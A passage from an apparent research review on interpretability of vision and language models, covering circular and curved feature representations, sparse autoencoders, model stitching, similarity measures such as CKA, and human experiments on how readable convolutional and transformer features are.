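Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this with an autoencoder that switches whole blocks of directions on and off instead of single ones. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. They then split the loop into Fourier modes, which are circles that the activation goes round once, twice or three times while the curve turns once. The first three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A large set of evenly spaced units with the clipped cosine response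 above would have 84% in the first mode and 15% in the second. More variance in the higher modes means the response changes more sharply with orientation.

The second mode is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this to explain Olah and colleagues' observation that some families of curve units repeat after a 180° rotation.

Any smooth response to a rotating stimulus traces a closed loop, so finding one is not surprising. The stronger evidence is that a few modes describe most of the loop. The ten units are samples of the loop, but they are also real components of the computation, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each of them separately.

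### Days and months in language models

To look for circles in language models, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity. They reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and applied their two scores to each reconstruction. In layer 7 of GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. Of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined score. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no obvious interpretation.

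To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

The researchers then edited the activation at the word for the starting day. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation to a point on a circle, moved that point to the position for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word, so two coordinates were nearly enough to specify the day.

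The seven days could still be separate features that happen to sit on a ring. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The first moved the activation towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday, as expected if the model represents time continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved activations from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually.

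### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many documents have lines of limited width, and a language model that continues such a document has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens without their lengths, so it must learn to count characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

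Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe after the first layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while bending in others. On the helix (cos t, sin t, t), for example, the third coordinate gives t exactly, although the curve needs three dimensions.

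A curve is more useful than a line for representing 150 counts. On a line, spacing the counts far enough apart to distinguish them requires a very wide range of activation sizes, and normalisation removes the differences in length that would distinguish the counts. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long.

The second reason is that attention can compare two curves by rotating one of them. Newline tokens carry the width of the line they end, and certain attention heads compare this width with the current count. A simplified version places both on a circle, with 2° per character. If a head rotates the count i forward by five characters before comparing it with the width k, the attention score is

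cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 120 characters wide. If i and k were single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product, which has no peak near the end of the line.

One such head is not enough because, in the simplified version, its score is the same with no characters left as with ten. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads with different offsets, whose outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

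Three interventions support this account:

- Gurnee and colleagues set the subspace for the character count to zero in one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline.
- They took a prompt that was 42 characters into a line, with "aluminum" as the next word. Within the six dimensions, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line.
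- They inserted the characters @@, which mark a new starting point for counting in some computer code. Heads that usually attend to the previous newline also attended to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that distracted these heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The first two interventions show that the model uses the subspace, but they would also work if the counts were arranged differently inside it. The evidence for the curve's role comes from the attention weights, which align each count with a slightly larger line width.

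### Convex regions in DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel, Wang and colleagues propose a more general structure than a circle for image models. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on DINOv2 and found that the directions were more similar to one another than they would be if features were nearly perpendicular, as is usually assumed. The patch tokens of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed positional information.

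That information shrank to a plane in the last layers. Since a patch's row and column vary independently, the plane is probably reducible by Engels and colleagues' test, unlike the circle for days of the week.

Fel and colleagues suggest that a token is a sum of points, one from each of several convex regions. Each point is a weighted average of a few landmarks at the corners of its region. A token might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures.

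The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. For example, the Minkowski sum of the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is a 2×1 rectangle.

Attention produces this kind of shape because each head outputs a weighted average of the value vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. But the value vectors change with every image, so this doesn't give the network a fixed set of landmarks. The MLPs also add outputs that are not averages. The argument applies equally to language models.

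Fel and colleagues report three measurements, which they describe as preliminary evidence. In the first, a straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the path stays close partly by construction, and because a sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two points in it shouldn't leave it. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different combinations of regions, which the hypothesis allows, or if real tokens fill the shape unevenly.

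They also reconstructed each image's tokens as weighted averages of landmarks. With about ten landmarks per image, the error was lower than the sparse autoencoder's, but those landmarks were specific to one image, whereas the autoencoder used the same dictionary for all of them. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components fitted to the same image would have at most the same squared error. Low dimension could therefore explain the result without convexity. The landmarks also fell into groups that tended to be active together, as expected if the regions are separate, but ordinary correlations between features could produce such groups too.

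The hypothesis would be weakened if tokens from new images lay far outside the regions fitted to earlier ones, or if later layers failed to treat the midpoint between two "rabbit" tokens as a rabbit. It would also be weakened if pushing a token past a landmark kept strengthening the concept, because the hypothesis predicts that the effect should level off.

Such tests need to fix the regions in advance, because the same shape can have several decompositions. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. If one set of regions fails, another may still fit. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the choice, which would also make the hypothesis easier to refute.

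### Finding curved features with linear tools

All these shapes might still be compatible with a linear account. A circle lies in a plane, and Haiku's character counts lie almost entirely in six dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace. Researchers can therefore find them with principal components and linear probes.

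Sparse autoencoders also find features that need more than one direction, but tend to split each one across many dictionary directions. Suppose the dictionary has directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on a unit circle. A point at 45° then needs two of them, each with a strength of 0.71, for a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. Adding a direction at 45° reduces this to λ. With 24 evenly spaced directions, the penalty is at most about 1.01λ for any point, so adding more reduces it very little. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found the same small gains on a toy circle and warns that the extra directions may be taken from rarer features.

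Bhalla and colleagues measured this splitting in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with five types of sparse autoencoder. An efficient autoencoder would represent a curve with about as many directions as the curve's subspace has dimensions, but all five types used many more on average. Individual directions covered overlapping parts of a curve, so examining them one at a time would show a collection of narrow features. Among the directions for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

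The splitting has limits, since Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's character count into very similar ranges. They consider the ten features and the curve equally valid descriptions of the count, but the curve is simpler.

Block autoencoders like the one in *Structuring Sparsity* are one possible remedy. On artificial data made from sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, they recovered 93–97% of the variance in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This test favoured block autoencoders because the data matched their assumptions. On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16.

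These results don't show that all curved features are so compact. Researchers found these examples with principal components and autoencoders, which detect features in small subspaces well but could miss one that bends through hundreds of dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity*, *Into the Rabbit Hull* and Bhalla and colleagues' study share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

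### Which claims of a clean vector space survive

Addition survives best, at least as a working assumption. Engels and colleagues keep the idea that an activation is a sum of features and allow each feature a small subspace in place of a direction:

h = Σ V_i f_i

Here f_i holds the feature's coordinates and the columns of V_i span its subspace. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. If a feature is one-dimensional, V_i has one column. Haiku's almost perpendicular subspaces for word length and remaining characters fit this description, but nobody has shown that whole activations decompose this way.

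Length can still measure strength, but only together with an angle. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2's circle of days widens along a further direction that tracks strength, forming a shape like a cone. The angle gives the day, and the distance from the tip gives the strength.

The angle between two activations is a less reliable guide to how similar their meanings are. In Haiku, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two character counts falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by packing points into six dimensions so that each stays close to its neighbours and away from all the others. Two distant counts can therefore have more similar vectors than two moderately distant ones, because there are too few dimensions to keep all the vectors perpendicular.

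How researchers find a subspace partly determines whether it keeps its meaning between layers. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues compared a plane from the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 with a probe trained directly on that layer's activations. At layer 8, intervening with either one changed the model's answers about days. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still changed them, but the probe had almost no effect.

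## Whether the two architectures arrive at the same representation

A direction that has an effect in one layer can lose it in another layer of the same network, so a direction found in a ResNet is unlikely to carry over unchanged to a vision transformer. The two networks could still represent the same things in different coordinates, but whether we count their representations as the same depends on which differences we ignore.

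### What "the same" can mean

The three mappings that Kapoor and colleagues used to compare training runs give three standards for calling two layers the same. The layers can match after reordering the units, after a rotation, which preserves all distances, or only after a general linear map, which may not preserve them. Under a fourth standard, two layers are interchangeable if the rest of a network works equally well with either.

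Suppose network A represents three photographs as P = (0, 0), Q = (2, 0) and R = (0, 1). Network B triples the second number, so its vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). A matrix can convert one set into the other exactly, but a rotation can't, because rotations preserve distances and P and R are 1 apart in A but 3 apart in B. The CKA between the two layers is 0.75, and the photograph most similar to P is R in A but Q in B. Yet any later layer that multiplies these vectors by a matrix would give the same output for B as for A if its weights on the second number were divided by three.

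One layer can also replace another without matching it completely. If B had a third coordinate that later layers did not use, A could replace B even though no matrix could recover that coordinate from A.

### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to test whether layers are interchangeable. The method joins the bottom layers of one trained network to the top layers of another, freezes both, and trains a small connecting layer between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a large study. If B supplies the first ℓ layers, A supplies the rest and s is the connecting layer, then

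penalty = min over s of error(A_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B_≤ℓ) − error(A)

A penalty of 3 points means three more mistakes per hundred images than A makes with its own layers.

The connecting layer has to be weak, or it could learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution for convolutional networks and a single matrix applied to every token for a ViT. To check that these layers were weak enough, they put an untrained network at the bottom. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so the connecting layer couldn't learn the task by itself.

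Stitching together two networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave a penalty of at most about 3 points on CIFAR-10, whether the pair were ResNets, plain convolutional networks or ViTs. On ImageNet, the bottom layers of ResNet-50s trained without labels also worked under the top layers of one trained with labels. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000 when they replaced its own. CKA can't detect that one network's layers are better than another's because it gives the same score in both directions.

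None of this work connects a convolutional network to a transformer. Bansal and colleagues used similar architectures and warned that stitching different ones requires a careful choice of connecting layer. The last stage of ResNet-50 outputs 49 positions with 2,048 channels each, whereas ViT-B/16 takes 197 tokens with 768 coordinates each. A layer connecting the two would have to resize the grid and create a class token, as well as map the 2,048 channels to 768 coordinates.

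The constant-width ConvNeXt and a ViT that classifies from the average of its tokens would be a fairer pair, since their activations have the same shape. Even then, the penalty could depend on which network is at the bottom. A ViT's upper layers need each token to contain its position, but a ConvNeXt's channels contain position only as far as padding provides it. With the ViT at the bottom, the ConvNeXt's upper layers would get position from the grid. A penalty that is high only when the ConvNeXt is at the bottom could therefore reflect missing position information rather than different visual features.

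A stitch can also fail because of how researchers train the connecting layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the simple training method fails between large vision transformers such as CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, but that training the layer to match the target model's features makes stitching feasible. A low penalty is therefore good evidence that two layers are compatible, but a high one is weaker evidence that they aren't.

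### Why a CKA score can mislead

CKA needs no extra training, so researchers use it more often than stitching. Raghu and colleagues, for example, used it to compare ViTs and ResNets. The two methods can give very different results. When Bansal and colleagues compared ResNet-18s trained with and without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

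A few directions with high variance can dominate the score. Suppose two layers share one coordinate with a variance of 100, and each has 100 other coordinates with a variance of 1 that are unrelated between the layers. With plenty of data, their CKA is

100² / (100² + 100) = 0.99

although 100 of the 101 coordinates have nothing in common. A single input can have a similar effect. If two unrelated units have values of about 1 on 999 images and 100 on the same remaining image, their CKA rises from about 0 to 0.83. Massive activations and high-norm tokens make this a practical concern for transformers.

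CKA also doesn't detect some differences that affect how well a network works. Bansal and colleagues point out that shuffling the positions in a layer leaves CKA unchanged, because a shuffle is a kind of rotation. The shuffle would make the layer useless to a convolutional network, and a 1×1 connecting layer couldn't undo it.

The number of images matters too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual form of CKA gives unrelated layers a positive score, which grows with their width and shrinks with the number of inputs n. For layers of widths d₁ and d₂ whose units are independent and vary equally, it is roughly

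√( d₁/(n + d₁) · d₂/(n + d₂) )

Two layers of random activations, one as wide as ResNet-50's last stage and the other as wide as ViT-B/16, would have a similarity score of about 0.53 with 1,024 images and 0.02 with 50,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline score is lower, but wide networks can still score higher than narrow ones even when their representations are no more similar.

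When researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, deeper networks make a high score by chance more likely. A ViT with 12 blocks and a ResNet with 16 have 192 possible pairs, and the highest of 192 chance scores will usually be well above the average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which activations belong to which input in one network and recomputing the score each time, for 200 shuffles in total. They set scores below the top 5% of this shuffled distribution to zero and rescale the rest. If the cut-off were 0.53, a raw score of 0.60 would become (0.60 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.15. When they report the best pair of layers, they also take the best pair in every shuffle.

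### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and even in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and computes the fraction that appear in both lists.

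Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of scenes. Models that performed well on a wide range of other visual tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

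The vision–language scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours, that means the lists shared fewer than two on average. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance rank from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose steadily with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are. For example, images at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same order of neighbours as images at 0, 1 and 30.

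*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues originally found only "a very weak trend" with CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that shared-neighbour measures depend on which inputs are close to each other, while CKA depends on the size of every similarity. A difference between their results therefore need not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

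Agreement about neighbours also weakens when the neighbours are harder to tell apart. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the scores between vision and language models fall sharply on larger sets of inputs if k is fixed, but stay stable if k grows in proportion. A plausible reading is that the models all place a spaniel closer to other dogs than to a car, but differ more in which of a thousand spaniels they place closest to it.

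This research doesn't settle whether convolution and attention lead to the same representation. Huh and colleagues' 78 models differed in objective and data as well as architecture, and alignment could rise overall even if a consistent gap remained between the two architectures.

### Units and features in several networks

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) compared the architectures unit by unit. They used three ResNet-50s (one trained with class labels, one with captions and one without labels), two ViTs trained without labels, and three networks that generate images. For 1,600 generated images, they resized the activation maps to the same size and computed the correlation between units over all images and positions. They kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five best matches.

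Typically about 50 concepts emerged, including contours, the colour red and parts of animals. This suggests that some individual units in ResNets and ViTs represent the same features. Dravid and colleagues used values after the ReLU or GELU, so in the ViTs they compared the MLPs' hidden units, where Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that units should match. But a base-size ViT has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of these units, so the matches may cover only a small part of the network.

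A mutual match can also be loose. In one case, units matched as detectors of a dog's tongue were active where the tongue would normally be, although it wasn't visible. Image reconstruction gave stronger evidence for the matches. When a generator reconstructing real images also had to reproduce the matched activations, a standard measure of image quality rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, so the matched units carried useful information from one network to another.

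Dravid and colleagues had no success with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) later matched units between diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP's ViTs, and between language models from different families, but all of these models are transformers.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for shared directions as well as shared units. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one set of feature strengths. At each training step, one model's encoder computes the strengths from that model's activations, and the decoders are trained to reconstruct the activations of all three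 models from them.

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. The hundred or so most important features usually responded to the same patches, with all three active together in 50–80% of cases. Some features were specific to one model, such as certain DINOv2 features for converging lines and other cues to perspective.

The training objective favours shared features, so finding them isn't surprising by itself. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore compared the shared dictionary with those of autoencoders trained separately on each model. Only 38% of the shared features had a reasonably close match (a cosine above 0.5) in the ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's, although the overlap was far above a random baseline.

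All three models are transformers, so the experiment shows agreement across training methods, not across architectures. A ResNet would be simple to add because each model has its own encoder and can have its own width. Its grid would need resizing to line up with the ViTs' patches, just as Thasarathan and colleagues resized DINOv2's.

### Textures in VGG-19 and three transformers

The clearest evidence for a difference comes from *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, July 2026), which compared VGG-19, a convolutional classifier, with three transformers: CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2 and iGPT. The test images were 5,640 photographs of textures, three artificial copies of each, random noise, and photographs of objects. The simplest copies were black-and-white patterns, the next were grey textures that kept some larger structure, and the most realistic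 were in colour.

Their measure, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in network A and finds its rank among the neighbours in network B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σ_i r_B(i, nearest neighbour of i in A)

where N is the number of images. If the nearest neighbours always agree, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, close to zero. If the networks are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. De Paolis and colleagues averaged both directions and reported 1 − Δ, so higher scores mean more agreement.

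The transformers agreed strongly with one another on every kind of texture. VGG-19 agreed with them only weakly on artificial textures, but the agreement score rose to about 0.5 for real textures and 0.75 for objects. Even 0.75 is a fairly loose match, because with 5,640 images it means that an image's nearest neighbour in one network was on average about its 700th nearest in the other.

They also compared representations of the originals with those of their copies inside each network. The score among real textures and the two more elaborate kinds of copy was 0.9 or higher in the transformers and about 0.1 in VGG-19. The transformers also matched human judgements more closely. In an experiment, 51 people saw three textures for a fifth of a second and then picked the odd one out. This should be easier when two kinds of texture look less alike, which corresponds to a higher Δ. Their accuracy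 had a correlation of 0.94–0.96 with Δ in the transformers and 0.66 in VGG-19. Each correlation is based on only six pairs of texture types, too few to show clearly that 0.66 and 0.96 differ.

De Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture is the main cause, but VGG-19 is both their only convolutional network and the only one of their four models trained on class labels, so training on labels could be the cause instead. Testing a ViT trained on the same labels would separate these explanations. De Paolis and colleagues also describe all four models as trained on ImageNet, whereas Dravid and colleagues list a web collection of images and text as CLIP's training data.

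The treatment of position could matter even more. De Paolis and colleagues averaged the transformers' tokens, but describe no such step for VGG-19. If its grids kept their positions, two pieces of the same fabric with shifted threads would have very different vectors. The results for the realistic copies give some reason to suspect that they did. The copying algorithm adjusts an image until the correlations between VGG-19's channels, summed over positions, match those of the original. VGG-19 should therefore represent copies and originals similarly in a comparison that ignores position, yet it scored only 0.1.

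The transformers' directions did not stay fixed between real textures and their artificial copies, even when the neighbours agreed. De Paolis and colleagues trained linear probes to name the category of real textures and then tested them on the copies. The probes failed in every network, including the transformers with scores above 0.9. Real and artificial textures can have the same neighbours within their own sets while lying in different parts of the activation space.

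In a much larger study, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used CKA to compare 594 vision models with recordings of human brain activity. The difference was smaller but in the same direction, with transformers matching the brain slightly better than convolutional networks at equal ImageNet accuracy. Differences in width or training could also explain a gap that small.

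### How much comes from shared data and objectives

Two networks can form similar representations because they learned from the same kind of photographs. Bansal and colleagues tested the role of labels by training a ResNet-18 only to distinguish animals from objects, then stitching its layers into a network that recognised ten classes. The first half of the ResNet-18's layers worked as well as the layers they replaced. The same was true for networks trained with 10% or 50% random labels, but not for one trained on entirely random labels. Early features therefore seem to depend heavily on the images and only loosely on the exact task.

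Later layers depend more on the objective. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of CLIP, which is trained with captions, were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were. The similarity fell after further training on ImageNet classes, even though the architecture stayed the same. Raghu and colleagues similarly made a ViT more like a ResNet by averaging its tokens, without removing attention.

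Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, so researchers can change the architecture while keeping the data and objective the same. Meta distilled a large DINOv3 vision transformer into smaller ViTs and into ConvNeXts. If a ConvNeXt reproduces the outputs well, convolutions can compute nearly the same final features as attention. But that wouldn't show that the ConvNeXt would have learned those features without a transformer to copy.

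Comparing a ViT and a ConvNeXt distilled from the same teacher would test the effect of architecture better than comparing either student with the teacher. The students' final outputs should agree because both learned the same target, but that target does not directly constrain their middle layers. Researchers could compare those layers using stitching and calibrated similarity scores, with two ViT students trained from different random initialisations as a baseline. If the ViT and ConvNeXt differed more than the two ViTs did, the extra difference would be hard to attribute to the data or the objective.

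## How well people can read the features of each architecture

Two networks can represent much the same things, yet people may find one network's features easier to understand. To compare architectures in this respect, researchers need a way to measure whether someone has understood a feature.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the photographs that activate it most, or by generating a synthetic image that activates it even more. Both kinds of picture can be convincing but misleading. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects beaks, claws or blue sky. The top photographs also leave out images that activate the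 unit moderately, which are far more common.

Prediction is a stricter test. Someone who has understood a unit from examples should be able to tell which of two new images activates it more, or where in a new image it is active. The test also works for features without a label, whereas Network Dissection can only detect concepts labelled in advance.

### Nine image models and 767 units

Zimmermann and colleagues used this test to compare nine image models:

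- four older convolutional networks: GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201
- two newer designs, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B
- a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B trained on 400 million images with captions
- a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes designed to fool it

The study tested about 84 randomly chosen units from each model, 767 in total. In the convolutional networks, a unit's activation was the average over its feature map. In the ViTs, the study tested only units in the feedforward layers (the MLPs), so the scores don't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream.

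Participants saw nine photographs that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one of each kind, and chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly. The researchers collected 133,310 responses and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks, about 30 for each unit and type of example.

With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the answer, they recognised it in about 60% of trials. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT scored below GoogLeNet, although GoogLeNet is much older and smaller. Since ConvNeXt has no attention, attention can't be the only reason for the lower scores. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did for every model tested with both. Zimmermann and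 colleagues left the ViTs out of that comparison because they found no sound way to generate synthetic images for ViTs.

The 80% accuracy comes from the easiest version of the task, in which both new photographs are extreme cases. The researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and its caption-trained version. Accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and it fell further at the 95th. With synthetic examples, accuracy was close to guessing even at the 99th percentile. People had evidently learned to recognise extreme cases without understanding most of the unit's behaviour. The researchers did not test a transformer on the harder versions, so only the results from the easiest version can be used to compare the architectures.

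### How the task affects the ranking

People can sometimes solve the two-choice task without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating examples include corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range. Participants should have scored 50%, but scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the ViT.

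In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which reverses the ranking, with the ViT about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own. But ResNet-50 had less room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score gives 23/40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.569 for the ViT. The ranking therefore depends on how we correct for the shortcut, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer either architecture.

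Human experiments are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. A follow-up paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. The score uses a model of how similar two images look to people. The project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports applying the score to every unit of 835 models. According to Colin and colleagues, the differences between models come mainly from a minority of very uninterpretable units, which are linked to superposition.

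The automated score removes the limit on sample size, but it still tests single units. If a model represents its features along other directions, its units could be hard to read even if its features are not hard to read. Colin and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments on convolutional networks, in which testing units could hide differences between models because superposition affects some models more than others.

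### Training a sparse autoencoder on a grid or a list of tokens

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers test directions instead of units. An SAE processes one vector at a time, so researchers first have to choose which vectors to take from a network.

In a convolutional network, the natural input for dictionary learning is the activations of all the channels at one position. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph in proportion to the strength of their activations, because most positions show background and have weak activations. Weighting the sample this way saves computation but gives weak features less influence on the dictionary.

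The same rule would work badly in some vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, it would raise the share of high-norm background tokens in the training data from about 2.4% to about 20%. Ro and colleagues instead sampled four patch tokens at random from each image, and Colin and colleagues used all of them.

An autoencoder trained on single positions or tokens uses the same dictionary for the whole image, so it can show where each feature is active. It can't combine evidence from several positions, so if one position contains an eye and another a mouth, it can find a "face" feature only where the network has already combined information from both. A transformer's tokens carry information about their positions, so some directions in the dictionary may represent location instead of content.

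Researchers can also train a dictionary on one vector per image. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used the class token to follow features through a ViT's layers over the course of training. Early in training, features often moved to a different layer, more often to an earlier layer than a later one. A class-token dictionary shows which images contain a feature but not where in the image it appears.

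Averaging over positions also discards a feature's location and weakens features that cover only a small part of the image. A feature with a strength of 10 on four of 196 patches and zero elsewhere has an average strength of only about 0.2.

### New features in InceptionV1

Besides finding new curve detectors, the autoencoders in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* split some units into simpler parts. One unit, for example, responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder represented it with a general boundary feature and a separate feature for fur.

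Another unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. To check whether the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, the study trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose. The third feature therefore seems to depend more on the autoencoder's settings than on the network.

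InceptionV1's layers contain parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The curve features came from an autoencoder trained only on the 5×5 branch of layer 3b, because each feature seemed likely to stay within one branch. An autoencoder trained on all the branches showed that many features are spread across them. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also found examples of superposition across layers. Researchers can therefore miss features in a convolutional network if they examine only one branch or layer.

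The curve study presents its features as examples rather than as the results of systematic testing. Its plots of responses to artificial curves are good evidence for the new curve detectors, but its other interpretations rely mostly on inspecting images.

### Six vision transformers

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to many vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in DINOv2, in an image generator and in a model that takes both images and text.

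Colin and colleagues tested SAE features with people, comparing two ViTs trained on class labels with four foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data): DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features in each model's final representation that contributed most to an ImageNet classifier's prediction. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per model.

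Participants studied a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. In the localisation task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

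s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If 70% of pixels are at or below the mean and the clicked pixel ranks at the 94th percentile, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, but random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, where p_μ is the fraction of pixels at or below the mean. In this example, that is 0.4. Random clicks score lower on a focused feature than on a diffuse one because fewer of its pixels are above the mean.

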